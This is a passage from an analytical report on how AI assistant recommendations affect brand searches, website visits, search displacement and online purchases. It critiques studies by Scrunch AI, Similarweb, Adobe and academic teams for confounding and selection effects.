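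To check, Iannelli and Ai compared recommended brands with brands in the same category that the same answers left out. The person, conversation and week were the same for both brands, and the person had no recent contact with either.

| Lift over seven days, in points | Recommended brand | Similar brands not named |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Visits to the brand's own site | 2.7 | 0.3 |
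| Visits to retailers' pages about it | 0.8 | 0.3 |

This is the best evidence in the study, because general browsing or interest in the whole category should have raised both columns, and the right-hand column barely moved. The result for retailers is weaker than the other two because the intervals for named and unnamed brands overlap.

Where people go after a mention depends on how companies sell the product. Iannelli and Ai repeated the analysis for all mentions in three more categories. After mentions of beauty brands, visits to retailers rose by 2.9 points, but visits to the brands' own sites did not rise. For sportswear, searches rose by 2.5 points while visits to retailers hardly changed. For headphones and other audio products, all three measures rose. Iannelli and Ai also used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each brand was, and found no reliable sign that lesser-known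 brands gained more or less from a mention. But most brands on their list were famous, so this is weak evidence about small companies.

### Does it help to be named first?

In the paper, a brand's position in the assistant's answer made no clear difference to how much searches for it rose. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the brand named first, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for brands named third or later. This is surprising because people usually favor the top of a list.

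Scrunch's *The prompt-to-purchase pipeline*, a marketing article by Iannelli about data from February to May 2026, reports the opposite. It states that people become 389% more likely to search for brands named first, 148% more likely for brands in the middle and 50% more likely for brands named last. Both findings could be true, because the paper's figures cover every mention, while the article describes recommendations to new customers. The brand named first is also often the one the answer calls the best, which the article reports has a large effect too. Only the article's finding gives companies a reason to pay for help reaching the top of an answer.

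The article also reports larger effects overall, with searches rising from 3.28% to 9.24%. Its separate figures for each assistant show where much of this comes from. A mix of about 46% ChatGPT, 38% Gemini and 16% Claude reproduces all six of the article's overall before-and-after rates to within 0.03 points. Searches among Claude users rose from 4.4% to 23.6%, so Claude would contribute

$$0.16 \times (23.6 - 4.4) \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

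of the total rise of 6, or about half. Scrunch itself describes the Claude sample as thin and noisy, and the paper leaves Claude out of its comparison of assistants for lack of data. The paper's 4.3 points is a safer estimate than the article's 6.

### Why ChatGPT users respond more than Gemini users

The lifts after a recommendation were several times larger for ChatGPT than for Gemini.

| Lift over seven days, in points | ChatGPT | Gemini | Difference for people who use both (95% interval) |
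|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 6.6 | 1.5 | −0.9 (−3.6 to 1.9) |
| Visits to the brand's own site | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) |
| Visits to retailers' pages about it | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2) |

Iannelli and Ai argue that the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini arises mostly because they have different users, not because ChatGPT is more persuasive. Among people who used both, the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three outcomes. ChatGPT users were also more active in ways that have little to do with recommendations. About 21% of them clicked at least one link in an answer, compared with 9.5% of Gemini users, and people who clicked often in one assistant tended to click often in the other. ChatGPT users also searched more for fantasy creatures that the model had begun mentioning by mistake, though no company was trying to sell them.

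The argument is convincing for searches, where the gap between the two groups of users is 5.1 points, far outside the interval for people who used both. It is less convincing for visits to brands' own sites, where the gap is 2.9 points, well inside the interval. The comparison within users also covers a wider set of mentions than the other two columns, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable.

Iannelli and Ai also argue that the two assistants' answers are similar, because both recommended brands in 8.9% of their mentions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of assistants' outputs, suggests that this measure is too coarse. In that audit, ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended products, and Gemini in 7%. "A good option is Garmin" and "I'd buy the Garmin" both count as recommendations, but the second probably has more effect. Differences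 in users explain much of the gap between the assistants, and the wording of the answers may explain some of the rest.

### Similarweb's study of competing brands

Similarweb's analysts used a panel of US desktop users from July to December 2025 to find people who had asked ChatGPT about finance, travel or beauty and received a recommendation for a particular brand. They excluded people who had named the brand in their question or visited its site in the previous four weeks. They paired each recommended brand with a competitor and compared how many of the remaining people visited each brand's site within seven days. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits* lists the rates.

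| ChatGPT recommended | Visited that brand | Visited the competitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | 3.1% (Capital One) | 2.3 |
| Capital One | 14.2% | 3.8% (American Express) | 3.7 |
| Skyscanner | 9.5% | 7.6% (Kayak) | 1.3 |
| Kayak | 12.0% | 3.4% (Skyscanner) | 3.5 |
| Sephora | 7.9% | 3.3% (Ulta) | 2.4 |
| Ulta | 7.6% | 4.6% (Sephora) | 1.7 |

Similarweb's *Being Recommended in AI Makes Users 2.5x More Likely to Visit* takes its headline figure from the simple average of the six ratios. The title implies that recommendations cause the extra visits, but the ratios don't measure that effect directly because they compare two brands rather than the same brand with and without a recommendation. If everyone preferred Kayak to Skyscanner, Kayak would do well in this comparison even if recommendations had no effect.

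In the table, 12.0% of people visited Kayak when ChatGPT recommended it and 7.6% did when ChatGPT recommended Skyscanner, a difference of 4.4 points. Across the six brands, this difference ranges from 3.3 points for Sephora to 11.1 for Capital One and averages 5.4. The average ratio is again about 2.5, so the general popularity of the brands can't explain the result. This comparison is a better test, and it also comes closer to measuring steering.

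The remaining difficulty is that ChatGPT didn't assign its recommendations at random. Someone who asks for a card with airport lounge access may get a different answer from someone who wants simple cash back, and each of them might have found the same card through Google. The study's exclusions remove people who asked about the brand by name and people who had recently visited its site on the computer in the panel. They don't remove:

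- people who bank with Capital One on their phones;
- people who saw a television advertisement last week;
- people whose needs fit one of the two brands better.

In SparkToro's *New Research from Similarweb* (2026), Rand Fishkin, a marketing researcher who contributed to the study, lists "Would these users have found these brands anyway?" among the study's open questions.

According to PPC Land, Similarweb describes visibility in AI answers as "zero-sum", meaning that a recommended brand gains at its competitors' expense. The visit rates can't establish this without a comparison group that received no recommendation. Capital One's 3.1% visit rate after a recommendation for American Express might be lower than usual, or normal. Scrunch AI's data suggest otherwise, at least over a single week, because people moved toward the recommended brand while their visits to brands the answer left out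 also rose slightly. Competitors could still lose sales, since a person may visit three sites and buy from only one.

### How the visitors arrived

Similarweb also recorded how people reached the recommended brand's site. It calls these visits "AI-influenced", although some would have happened anyway.

| Route to the site | After a recommendation | Other visits |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 55.9% | 40.4% |
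| Direct, such as typing the address | 19.9% | 38.8% |
| Links on other websites | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Link in an AI assistant | 8.8% | 5.0% |

In Similarweb's data, only about one in eleven of the visits after a recommendation came through an AI link. Iannelli and Ai likewise found that links in the answers accounted for a tiny share of later visits to brands. A company that counts only referrals will therefore miss most of the people who visit after a recommendation. Multiplying its referrals by eleven would overstate the effect, though, because many of the other visits would have happened anyway. In Scrunch AI's data, 2.4 of the 5.5 points, or 44%, were above the baseline. Applying that share to Similarweb's visits would give about five visits caused by recommendations for each click on an AI link. This estimate is rough because it combines two panels and different sets of brands, and because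 ChatGPT has added many more links since Similarweb collected its data.

The difference between 55.9% and 40.4% is weaker evidence that recommendations send people to search engines. Nobody in the first group had visited the site in the previous four weeks. If the other visits include regular customers, more of them would probably come from a typed address or a bookmark, even if assistants had no effect. AI also influenced some of the other visits, since 5% of them came from a link in an assistant.

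Similarweb also found that visitors who had received a recommendation viewed more pages (12.0 versus 6.5) and stayed about twice as long. Search Engine Journal's *AI-Recommended Brands Saw 2.5x More Site Visits* notes that this is only a correlation. New customers may need more time to look around, and people who research a purchase with an assistant may be more thorough shoppers in general.

### What the two companies sell and withhold

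Scrunch AI and Similarweb both sell this kind of measurement, so they benefit from a finding that recommendations bring customers whom ordinary analytics miss. That is a reason to want the details an outsider would need to check the work. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Iannelli and Ai publish several results that hurt their sales pitch, including the misleading pooled estimate and the lack of an order effect.

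Scrunch AI doesn't publish its sample sizes, but the widths of its intervals allow a rough guess. The interval for site visits, 1.4 to 3.5 points, is about as wide as 2,000 independent cases would produce, and the other two outcomes imply a similar or slightly smaller number. The actual number of rows is probably larger, because several rows from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. With 2,000 cases, there would be about 110 visitors after a recommendation, compared with about 60 predicted from the earlier weeks.

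Similarweb mentions "thousands" of user journeys, divided among six recommendations, and its public summary gives no confidence intervals. If 500 people received the Skyscanner recommendation, for example, the gap between Skyscanner and Kayak would be only about 10 visitors, which could easily be due to chance.

### When the conversation and the visit have a common cause

The comparison with unnamed brands can't rule out that something the user read earlier led to both the recommendation and the visit. Suppose a runner has just read a review that praises Garmin's maps. She asks ChatGPT for a watch with good maps, ChatGPT recommends Garmin, and she visits Garmin's site that evening. The review led to both the recommendation and the visit, and she might have visited the site without asking ChatGPT. Visits to the site of Polar, which ChatGPT didn't name, don't increase in either case. She still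 counts as someone with no recent contact because the review was on neither Garmin's site nor a retailer's.

Many people may come to an assistant partway through their research. *The New Shape of Search* found that people opened other web pages before their first message to the assistant in 45.5% of sessions and after their last message in 38.9%. For ordinary searches, they opened other pages more often afterward (60.2%) than beforehand (46.7%).

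Such interests could account for the whole lift only if, without any recommendation, people would have searched for the brand two and a half times as often as in the earlier weeks and visited its site 1.8 times as often, while showing almost no extra interest in its competitors. That seems unlikely, but such interests could quite plausibly explain a good part of the lift, because assistants are designed to recommend whatever fits the request.

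Iannelli and Ai ran two further checks. The first excluded everyone who had recorded activity involving any listed brand in the category during the previous week. This left 92% of the cases and barely changed the results (4.3 points for searches, 2.9 for site visits and 0.8 for retailers). The second included only recommendations for brands the user hadn't named, and the lifts were 3.4, 2.2 and 0.7. These figures are the better guide to what an assistant adds by introducing a brand, and they are roughly a tenth to a third below the headline numbers. Neither check would exclude a runner who had already read a review of the brand.

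*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, shows how the timing of a conversation can exaggerate its apparent effect on searches. In the 30 minutes after receiving an answer while already browsing heavily, people searched Google 4.4 times as often as they normally would at that time of day. At equally busy moments when they received no answer, the same people searched 3.6 times as often as normal, so 76% of the apparent increase occurred even without an answer.

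This doesn't mean that 76% of the lift in the brand study is false. The busy moments made up only 4.5% of all answers, the outcome was any search at all, and the window was half an hour instead of a week. At quiet moments, the comparison found no false effect of this kind. The brand study is also partly protected, because a general burst of activity should raise searches for unnamed brands too. But Iannelli's theoretical result does apply to the brand study. Iannelli constructs two imaginary worlds, one in which answers cause searches and one in which they don't, that produce the same logs, so no analysis of the logs could tell them apart, however large the panel. Telling them apart would take outside information, such as an experiment that randomly decides which people see a recommendation.

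## Changes in what people search for and which sites they visit

Unlike Scrunch AI and Similarweb, most researchers have browsing records without the text of conversations. They can still estimate the effect of using an assistant at all by checking whether people who start using one then make fewer *conventional searches* (searches on Google, Bing or Yahoo) and whether they visit different websites.

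### Difference-in-differences

Comparing the same people before and after they start isn't enough, because searching also changes with school terms, holidays and jobs. Comparing users with non-users runs into selection effects. *Difference-in-differences* combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change among people who haven't started from the change among people who have. Here is an invented example:

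| | Searches a week in February | Searches a week in June |
|---|---|---|
| People who start using an assistant in March | 30 | 27 |
| People who start in September | 32 | 34 |

The September starters made 2 more searches a week in June than in February. If the March starters' searches had risen by the same amount without the assistant, they would have made 32 a week in June. They made 27, so the estimated effect is −5 searches a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given −3, and a comparison of the two groups in June would have given −7.

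In symbols, the estimated effect in week $t$ for people who started in week $g$ is

$$\text{effect}(g,t)=\left(\bar Y_{g,t}-\bar Y_{g,g-1}\right)-\left(\bar Y_{\text{later},t}-\bar Y_{\text{later},g-1}\right),$$

where $\bar Y_{g,t}$ is their average number of searches in week $t$, and "later" stands for people who still haven't started by then. The baseline is week $g-1$, just before adoption. Researchers calculate this for every starting week and then average the results for the same number of weeks since adoption, giving larger groups more weight.

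The comparison has to leave out people who started earlier. Suppose some people started in January, and their searches fell by 4 a week between February and June as they got used to asking ChatGPT instead. Comparing the March starters with them would give −3 − (−4) = +1, so ChatGPT would seem to have increased searching.

The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the assistant, searches in both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if one group searches more than the other. A student who signs up for ChatGPT because her dissertation is due breaks this assumption, since the dissertation alone would change how much she searches. Researchers usually check whether searches in the two groups changed similarly before adoption, but this can't reveal a change in someone's life that happens at the same time as adoption. The method also assumes that expecting to adopt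 the assistant doesn't change how much people search beforehand.

### Three studies of new users

Three research teams have applied versions of this method to US browsing panels run by Comscore. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) covers people who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard in roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) covers people who started between August 2023 and January 2024. Shi and colleagues used the same panel as for their referral counts to study households that started using ChatGPT from late October 2024 onward. All three teams date adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use.

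| Change in weekly searches | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users studied | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 households |
| First weeks | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | A rise | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) |
| Following months | −0.3, not significant (weeks 3–19) | A gradual decline, imprecisely measured (to week 12) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) |
| After 20 weeks | −7.1 (weeks 20–47) | Not studied | −13.8 (weeks 20–30) |

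Assistants probably did not cause the early rise. A person counts as an adopter only if they are at the computer in three successive weeks. Padilla and colleagues found that visits to email, shopping and news sites also rose at first. People may also turn to an assistant when they have a task that involves a lot of searching.

Gholami and colleagues conclude that assistants complement search in the short run, while Padilla and colleagues conclude that assistants partly replace it. They disagree mostly because they followed people for different lengths of time. If Padilla and colleagues had stopped after 12 weeks, they too would have found an early rise followed by no clear change. Gholami and colleagues also used an older form of regression that can compare new users with people who started earlier, and they warn against reading their results as causal.

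The later declines are large but imprecisely estimated. Padilla and colleagues found that people made 7.1 fewer searches a week after adoption, a 22% fall from 32.7, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 43%. Shi and colleagues found a 39% fall from the earlier average, with an interval of about 13% to 65%. These intervals overlap too much to show that displacement grew between the two periods, even though ChatGPT had gained web search in the meantime.

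These percentages also apply only to new users. About 3% of the households in Shi and colleagues' panel for this analysis used ChatGPT three weeks in a row. If those households had searched as much as the others, a 39% fall in their searches would have reduced the whole panel's total by only about 1%.

### Could something else explain the decline?

Padilla and colleagues argue that the delay makes a hidden cause unlikely. Such a cause would have to coincide with adoption, leave searching unchanged for about five months and then reduce it. That rules out many explanations, but the school calendar might produce this pattern. A student who starts using ChatGPT in March reaches week 20 in August, when she has less to look up. The comparison group corrects for this only if it contains a similar share of students.

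Padilla and colleagues' results for education websites give some reason to worry. Visits to online learning platforms, measured in page requests, fell by an estimated 124 a week, although the average before adoption was only 56. The estimated drop can exceed that average because it is measured from the single week before adoption and adjusted for the change in the comparison group. Either adopters used these platforms unusually heavily that week, or the comparison group's use later rose sharply, and school terms could explain both patterns. They also reran their analysis with randomly assigned adoption dates and found no effect. This helps check for errors in the method, but it can't rule out the influence of school terms, because random dates break any link between adoption and the school year.

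Searches containing question words such as "how" or "why" fell by 33%, another sign that people may have been asking an assistant instead. Searches consisting only of a website's name, such as "reddit", also fell by an estimated 30% or so, though this estimate isn't statistically significant because people made fewer than one such search a week. Padilla and colleagues say that these searches, unlike question searches, did not decline, but the similar estimates make that contrast weaker than it sounds.

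### Which websites people visit

Padilla and colleagues found no clear change in people's total page requests, but requests to sites outside the 1,000 most visited fell by 44% after 20 weeks. The researchers suggest that small sites lose visits because they depend on people discovering them through search.

Lost searches can explain only a small part of this decline. Page requests to the least-visited sites, which together receive a quarter of all traffic, fell by about 480 a week. Among the sites that get the fewest visitors from search engines, visits that began with a click on a search result fell by only about one a week. One visit can produce many page requests, but it is very unlikely to produce several hundred. Most of the decline must have another cause, such as people spending less time on small sites they already used.

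Gholami and colleagues found that new users visited more distinct websites. The increase began immediately and shrank over the 12 weeks but did not disappear. This finding and the finding of fewer requests to small sites could both be true. Someone who opens ten unfamiliar sites once each, but stops using a small tutoring site where she used to load 200 pages a week, visits more sites and makes fewer requests. Gholami and colleagues also point out that people may adopt an assistant when they take on research that requires many sources anyway.

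A separate group of 226 Chrome users, whose browser software recorded conversations as well as browsing, showed a similar pattern. Among those who used assistants, sessions with both an assistant and a search engine covered 20.8 sites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about 6 for an assistant alone. After adjustment for session length and other differences, using both tools was associated with only about two extra sites.

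After 70% of assistant prompts and 64% of search queries, people in the same group visited an outside website within five minutes. The 70% is a broader measure than the 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions that led to a referral in Shi and colleagues' data. It includes any website a person opened in those five minutes, such as a document they were already working on, while a referral requires a click from ChatGPT.

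Some of the time people save may also go to entertainment. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, a co-author's summary of a study with Michael Blank and Miao Ben Zhang, reports that ChatGPT adoption led people to spend more time on leisure browsing.

### A change that users did not choose

Shi and colleagues' second comparison uses the opening of ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on February 5, 2025, instead of relying on when households chose to adopt ChatGPT. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account didn't choose that date, so a new job or a deadline can't explain why their access changed that day.

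They compared 945 such households with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. Gemini users are a better comparison than people who avoid assistants, because they also used one. The table shows how the gap between the two groups changed over the 25 weeks from February 5, relative to the week before. The split at 18.5 searches a week divides the ChatGPT households roughly in half.

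| Households | Change in weekly ChatGPT sessions | Change in weekly conventional searches (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | 0.0 (−3.7 to 3.7) |
| Up to 18.5 searches a week beforehand | +0.11 | −3.7 (−6.4 to −1.1) |
| More than 18.5 searches a week beforehand | +0.13 | +2.9 (−3.4 to 9.2) |

Searches did not detectably change overall, but they fell by about 36% among households that had searched less to begin with. Shi and colleagues suggest that lighter searchers used Google more for tools and product questions, which an AI assistant's answer can replace, while heavier searchers used it more to reach social media.

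The recorded growth in ChatGPT use seems too small to explain this fall. Lighter searchers made 3.7 fewer searches a week but had only 0.11 more recorded ChatGPT sessions, or about 34 fewer searches for each extra session. A long conversation might replace several searches, but probably not 34. The panel records few conversations by people without accounts, so actual ChatGPT use may have grown much more. ChatGPT's web search may also have made existing sessions more useful, so that each replaced more searches, or something other than ChatGPT may have caused part of the fall.

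This comparison still assumes that the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini households would have stayed the same without the new feature. If Google improved Gemini that spring and its users searched less as a result, a similar fall among ChatGPT users would not show up in the comparison. The groups did not clearly diverge over the 18 weeks before the change, but the difference in the later part of that period was close to statistically significant (p = 0.068). Shi and colleagues call their statistical tests exploratory because they chose the method and the split between lighter and heavier searchers after trying alternatives. When they used all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline instead of one week, the fall among lighter searchers shrank from 3.7 to 2.8 searches a week.

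The estimates also depend heavily on the comparison group. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, combined three dates on which OpenAI extended web search to more users. Searches by households that gained access fell 9.4% relative to households that used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. The fall was 4.9% in a narrower comparison between two groups that already used ChatGPT. The comparison with Gemini users showed no overall change. These analyses cover different dates and households, but the estimates shrink as the comparison group becomes more like the people under study. This suggests that selection accounts for part of the larger figures.

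The February result estimates the effect of adding web search to ChatGPT for people who already used it, so it doesn't refute the estimated 39% decline among people who had just started using ChatGPT regularly.

### Displacement and steering

All these studies estimate how much assistants displace conventional search. They provide little evidence about which options assistants move people toward, which can vary independently of how much search they displace.

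A study that finds no change in total searches could miss a great deal of steering by AI assistants. Suppose 100 people ask ChatGPT for the best running watch instead of searching Google. If it recommends Garmin to all of them and each then searches Google for "Garmin", the number of searches stays the same, even though ChatGPT may have steered many of these people. If it instead names five watchmakers equally often and everyone goes straight to a shop, there are 100 fewer searches, but none of the five gains an advantage over the others.

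More detailed categories help only a little. Shi and colleagues estimate that visits from search engines to brands' own websites fell by 27% after February 5. With the longer baseline, the estimated fall is 10%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates combine brands such as Garmin and Polar, so they can't show whether visits shifted from one to the other. Padilla and colleagues had the text of most searches and could have counted searches for each brand, but they had no record of which brands the assistants had recommended. The evidence on whether people move toward recommended brands comes from joined panels. For example, Iannelli and Ai found that searches for a recommended brand rose by 4.3 percentage points.

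### Public search-volume indices

Google Trends, a free service, shows how interest in a particular search term changes over time, so it could in principle reveal which names are gaining. It doesn't publish the number of searches. Instead, it estimates the term's share of all Google searches in a chosen region and period, and scales the result so that the highest point is 100:

$$I_t = 100\times\frac{q_t/Q_t}{\max_s\,(q_s/Q_s)},$$

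where $q_t$ is the number of searches for the term at time $t$ and $Q_t$ is the number of all searches.

If an assistant suddenly began recommending a little-known watchmaker, the index for its name might jump within days, but the jump would be visible only if people had rarely searched for the name before. Iannelli and Ai estimate that 10,000 recommendations in a week would lead about 430 extra people to search for the brand. If each searched once, searches would rise 43% for a brand with 1,000 a week, but only 0.04% for a brand with a million.

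Even a clear jump in searches could have many causes other than an assistant's recommendations. Searches for running watches rise before Christmas and when a company advertises. The launch of a new watch might also bring news coverage that sends people to Google, and the same coverage might lead an assistant that searches the web to start recommending the watch. Searches and recommendations would then rise together, even if nobody acted on the recommendations.

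How often people search for a brand can also affect how often assistants recommend it. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, measures a brand's popularity by its monthly Google search volume in Italy and compares that with how often assistants mention the brand. If assistants favor brands that people already search for, those brands will have both high search volume and frequent mentions even if assistants have no influence on searches.

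Displacement can also distort the index. If people stop asking Google questions but keep typing in brand names, the total $Q_t$ falls and each brand's share rises. If total searches fell by 20% while searches for a brand stayed constant, that brand's share would rise by 25% without any increase in interest.

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by adding comparisons. Searches for other watchmakers' names would show the effect of Christmas and of a shrinking total. Past data would show whether searches for a name were already rising before the assistant began to recommend it, and *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026) preserves a year of real-time search trends from around the world. A country or language where the assistant had not changed could also serve as a comparison. For example, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search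 traffic totals for about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those for the German versions, before and after Google introduced AI summaries.

No published study appears to have used a search index in this way to measure what an assistant promotes. Researchers would also need to know when the assistant's recommendations changed, which they can't learn from the index. Repeated audits of the assistant's outputs could supply that date, but the effect of an advertising campaign that began in the same country in the same week would still look like the assistant's influence.

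## Purchases by people who came from an assistant

Shops record every order and the price paid, and they can often connect an order to an assistant if the customer arrived through a link in its answer. Because they don't record when the customer decided to buy, these sales may not be firmer evidence of the assistant's influence than searches or visits, even though they look it.

### How a shop credits a sale

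Suppose someone clicks a link to Garmin's online shop in a ChatGPT answer on Monday, looks at a watch and leaves. On Thursday they search Google for "Garmin", click a result and buy the watch. The rule in the shop's software determines which source gets the credit. Many rules include an *attribution window*, the longest time allowed between a click and an order for the click to count.

| Rule | Source credited with the sale |
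|---|---|
| Last click | Google |
| First click, 30-day window | ChatGPT |
| Every click, 7-day window | ChatGPT and Google |
| Every click, 1-day window | Google |

If ChatGPT and Google each get full credit under the third rule, the credited sales add up to more than the shop sold. None of the rules accounts for whether the customer would have bought the watch anyway.

Looser rules for what counts can produce very large totals. In *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*, Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, reports a total far larger than clicks from assistants could explain. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, usefully separates visits that begin with a click in an assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an AI agent placed itself.

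For visits that begin with a click, the usual measure of success is the *conversion rate*:

$$\text{conversion rate}=\frac{\text{visits that end in an order}}{\text{all visits}}$$

$$\text{revenue per visit}=\text{conversion rate}\times\text{average order value}$$

The denominator is visits, not people. Someone who visits three times and buys on the third has a conversion rate of 33%.

### Adobe's and Shopify's figures

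Adobe, which sells analytics software to retailers, compares visits that begin with a click in an AI tool with visits by other routes, such as email, social media and paid search. In August 2025, AI visits were 9% less likely to end in a purchase than other visits, according to *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). In every later month for which Adobe has published a comparison, AI visits were more likely to end in a purchase. The table adds figures from Adobe's review of the 2025 holidays, its report on July (2026) and its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

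| Period | Conversion rate of AI visits compared with others | Revenue per AI visit compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −9% | |
| Black Friday 2025 | +38% | |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | +17% | +35% |
| July 2026 | +60% | +53% |
| September 2026 | +90% | +83% |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | +72% | +103% |

Dividing the revenue ratio by the conversion ratio gives the relative size of orders. In September, AI visitors' orders were about 4% smaller than other visitors' (1.83 ÷ 1.90 = 0.96). On Cyber Monday they were about 18% larger (2.03 ÷ 1.72 = 1.18), perhaps because people used AI more for expensive products such as electronics.

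Adobe's comparison of Black Friday 2026 with the year before is based on the number of visits. *Adobe数据显示，美国黑五线上消费额达131亿美元创新高，AI来源流量同比翻倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that AI visits doubled. The $13.1 billion that Americans spent online that day covers all purchases, however the buyer reached the store. On Cyber Monday AI visits rose 91%, a marked slowdown from the year before, when Adobe's two-year figure implies they grew more than sevenfold.

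These figures are all relative, and Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* reports that Adobe would not reveal the conversion rates behind them. A 60% gap could mean 8% against 5%, or 0.8% against 0.5%. Adobe's analysis covers more than a trillion visits, but that total includes visits from every source, so it doesn't show how many orders came through AI. SE Ranking estimates that ChatGPT supplied 0.32% of websites' traffic in May 2026. If retailers received the same share, and those visits converted 90% better than the rest, ChatGPT visits would have produced very roughly 0.6% of orders.

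Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, also found rapid growth. Goodwin (2026), in *Shopify*, reports that AI referrals to its merchants rose 197%, nearly tripling, and brought first-time buyers who converted at a higher rate. Google still supplied the largest share of the merchants' traffic. The first-time buyers are of some interest because they weren't already a shop's customers, though they may have chosen the product before asking an assistant where to get it.

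### ChatGPT's visitors at 973 online shops

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026), the most detailed public study, gives the counts missing from Adobe's figures. It uses data from the Google Analytics accounts of 973 websites around the world, with $20 billion in combined annual revenue. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market-data company that supplied the records, though the paper states that Grips had no part in the study's design or interpretation.

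Their main analysis covers February to early August 2025. The rates in this table follow from the totals they publish.

| | Visits from ChatGPT | All visits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 4.1 million | 6.0 billion |
| Orders | 44,437 | 92.8 million |
| Conversion rate | 1.07% | 1.54% |
| Average order value | $137 | $124 |
| Revenue per visit | $1.47 | $1.91 |

ChatGPT links therefore led to about one order in 2,100. The conversion rate also depends on how it is averaged. Calculating a rate for each website and week and then averaging those rates gives 3.27% for all visits, more than twice the 1.54% in the table, because small shops then count as much as large ones.

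The totals mix together different kinds of shop, so Kaiser and Schulze also estimated a regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_{\text{route}}+\gamma_{\text{website}}+\delta_{\text{device}}+\mu_{\text{month}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a visit ends in an order. The last three terms absorb differences between websites, between phones and computers, and between months. The first term is what remains for the route, with ChatGPT set to zero. For unpaid search results it is 0.121, and since $e^{0.121}\approx1.13$, the odds of an order were 13% higher than for a visit from ChatGPT.

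| Route to the shop | Odds of an order compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Affiliate links, which earn a commission | +86% |
| Paid search | +45% |
| Direct | +33% |
| Email | +32% |
| Links on other websites | +24% |
| Unpaid search | +13% |
| Paid social media | −53% |

The gap with unpaid search was not statistically significant in five of the alternative analyses, including one limited to the final three months. Among groups with at least 1,000 visits in a week, the estimated gap was slightly reversed. By mid-2025, visitors from ChatGPT were probably about as likely to buy as visitors from unpaid search.

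Results also varied with what the websites sold. In complex categories, such as finance, vehicles and business services, ChatGPT's share of traffic was 4.6 times as high as in simple ones, and its visitors converted better than those from unpaid search. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that an assistant is more useful when a purchase takes a lot of comparing. They also warn that an "order" may mean something different in each category.

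### Why the results differ

Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT bought less often than most other visitors, while Adobe's recent figures show AI visitors buying much more often. Most of the conflict disappears when we compare the same months. Adobe reported that in July 2025 an ordinary visit brought in 128% more revenue than an AI visit, which means an AI visit was worth about 44% as much. In Kaiser and Schulze's totals for that spring and summer, the figure was 77%. Adobe's data first showed AI visitors buying more often than others in September 2025, a month after Kaiser and Schulze's data end.

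ChatGPT's conversion rate was already rising in Kaiser and Schulze's data. They projected the trend with four models, and in three of them ChatGPT would still trail unpaid search a year later. Adobe's figures suggest faster progress, but Adobe compares AI with a "non-AI" group that includes social media as well as search. Visitors from paid social media were the least likely to buy in Kaiser and Schulze's study, so an AI tool could beat the group's average and still have a lower conversion rate than Google.

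The mix of shops may also matter. Kaiser and Schulze compared routes to the same website, but Adobe's announcement doesn't describe any adjustment for differences between shops. If AI tools send people mainly to shops where every kind of visitor is likely to buy, AI visits will convert well in the combined data even if they are average at each shop. Adobe also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it scores retailers' pages on how well AI systems can read them. That interest is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because Adobe's figures for July and August 2025 were unfavorable to AI.

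### A high conversion rate without influence

Some people decide what to buy before they click. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) points out that someone who has already chosen a computer monitor may ask a chatbot just for a link to the shop, and that the shop can't tell when they made the choice.

An invented example shows how much difference visitors who have already decided what to buy can make. A shop gets 100,000 visits. In 5,000 of them, the visitor has already decided, and 20% of these visits end in an order. In the other 95,000, the visitor is browsing, and 2% end in an order. That makes 1,000 + 1,900 = 2,900 orders. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 visits come through an assistant's link instead of the usual route, that the visitors buy what they would have bought anyway, and that 200 of them had already decided.

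| Route | Visits | Already decided | Orders | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's link | 1,000 | 200 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Other routes | 99,000 | 4,800 | 2,844 | 2.9% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,900 | 2.9% |

In this example, the assistant's visitors convert at a 95% higher rate than other visitors, a slightly larger gap than in Adobe's September figures, even though the assistant caused no sales. The difference in how many had already decided to buy, one in five of the assistant's visitors compared with about one in twenty of the others, is enough to produce this gap.

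An assistant can also raise the conversion rate by replacing visits. Someone who used to open a shop's website three times before buying a watch may now compare watches in ChatGPT and visit the site once. The shop sells one watch either way, but the conversion rate for that shopper rises from 33% to 100%.

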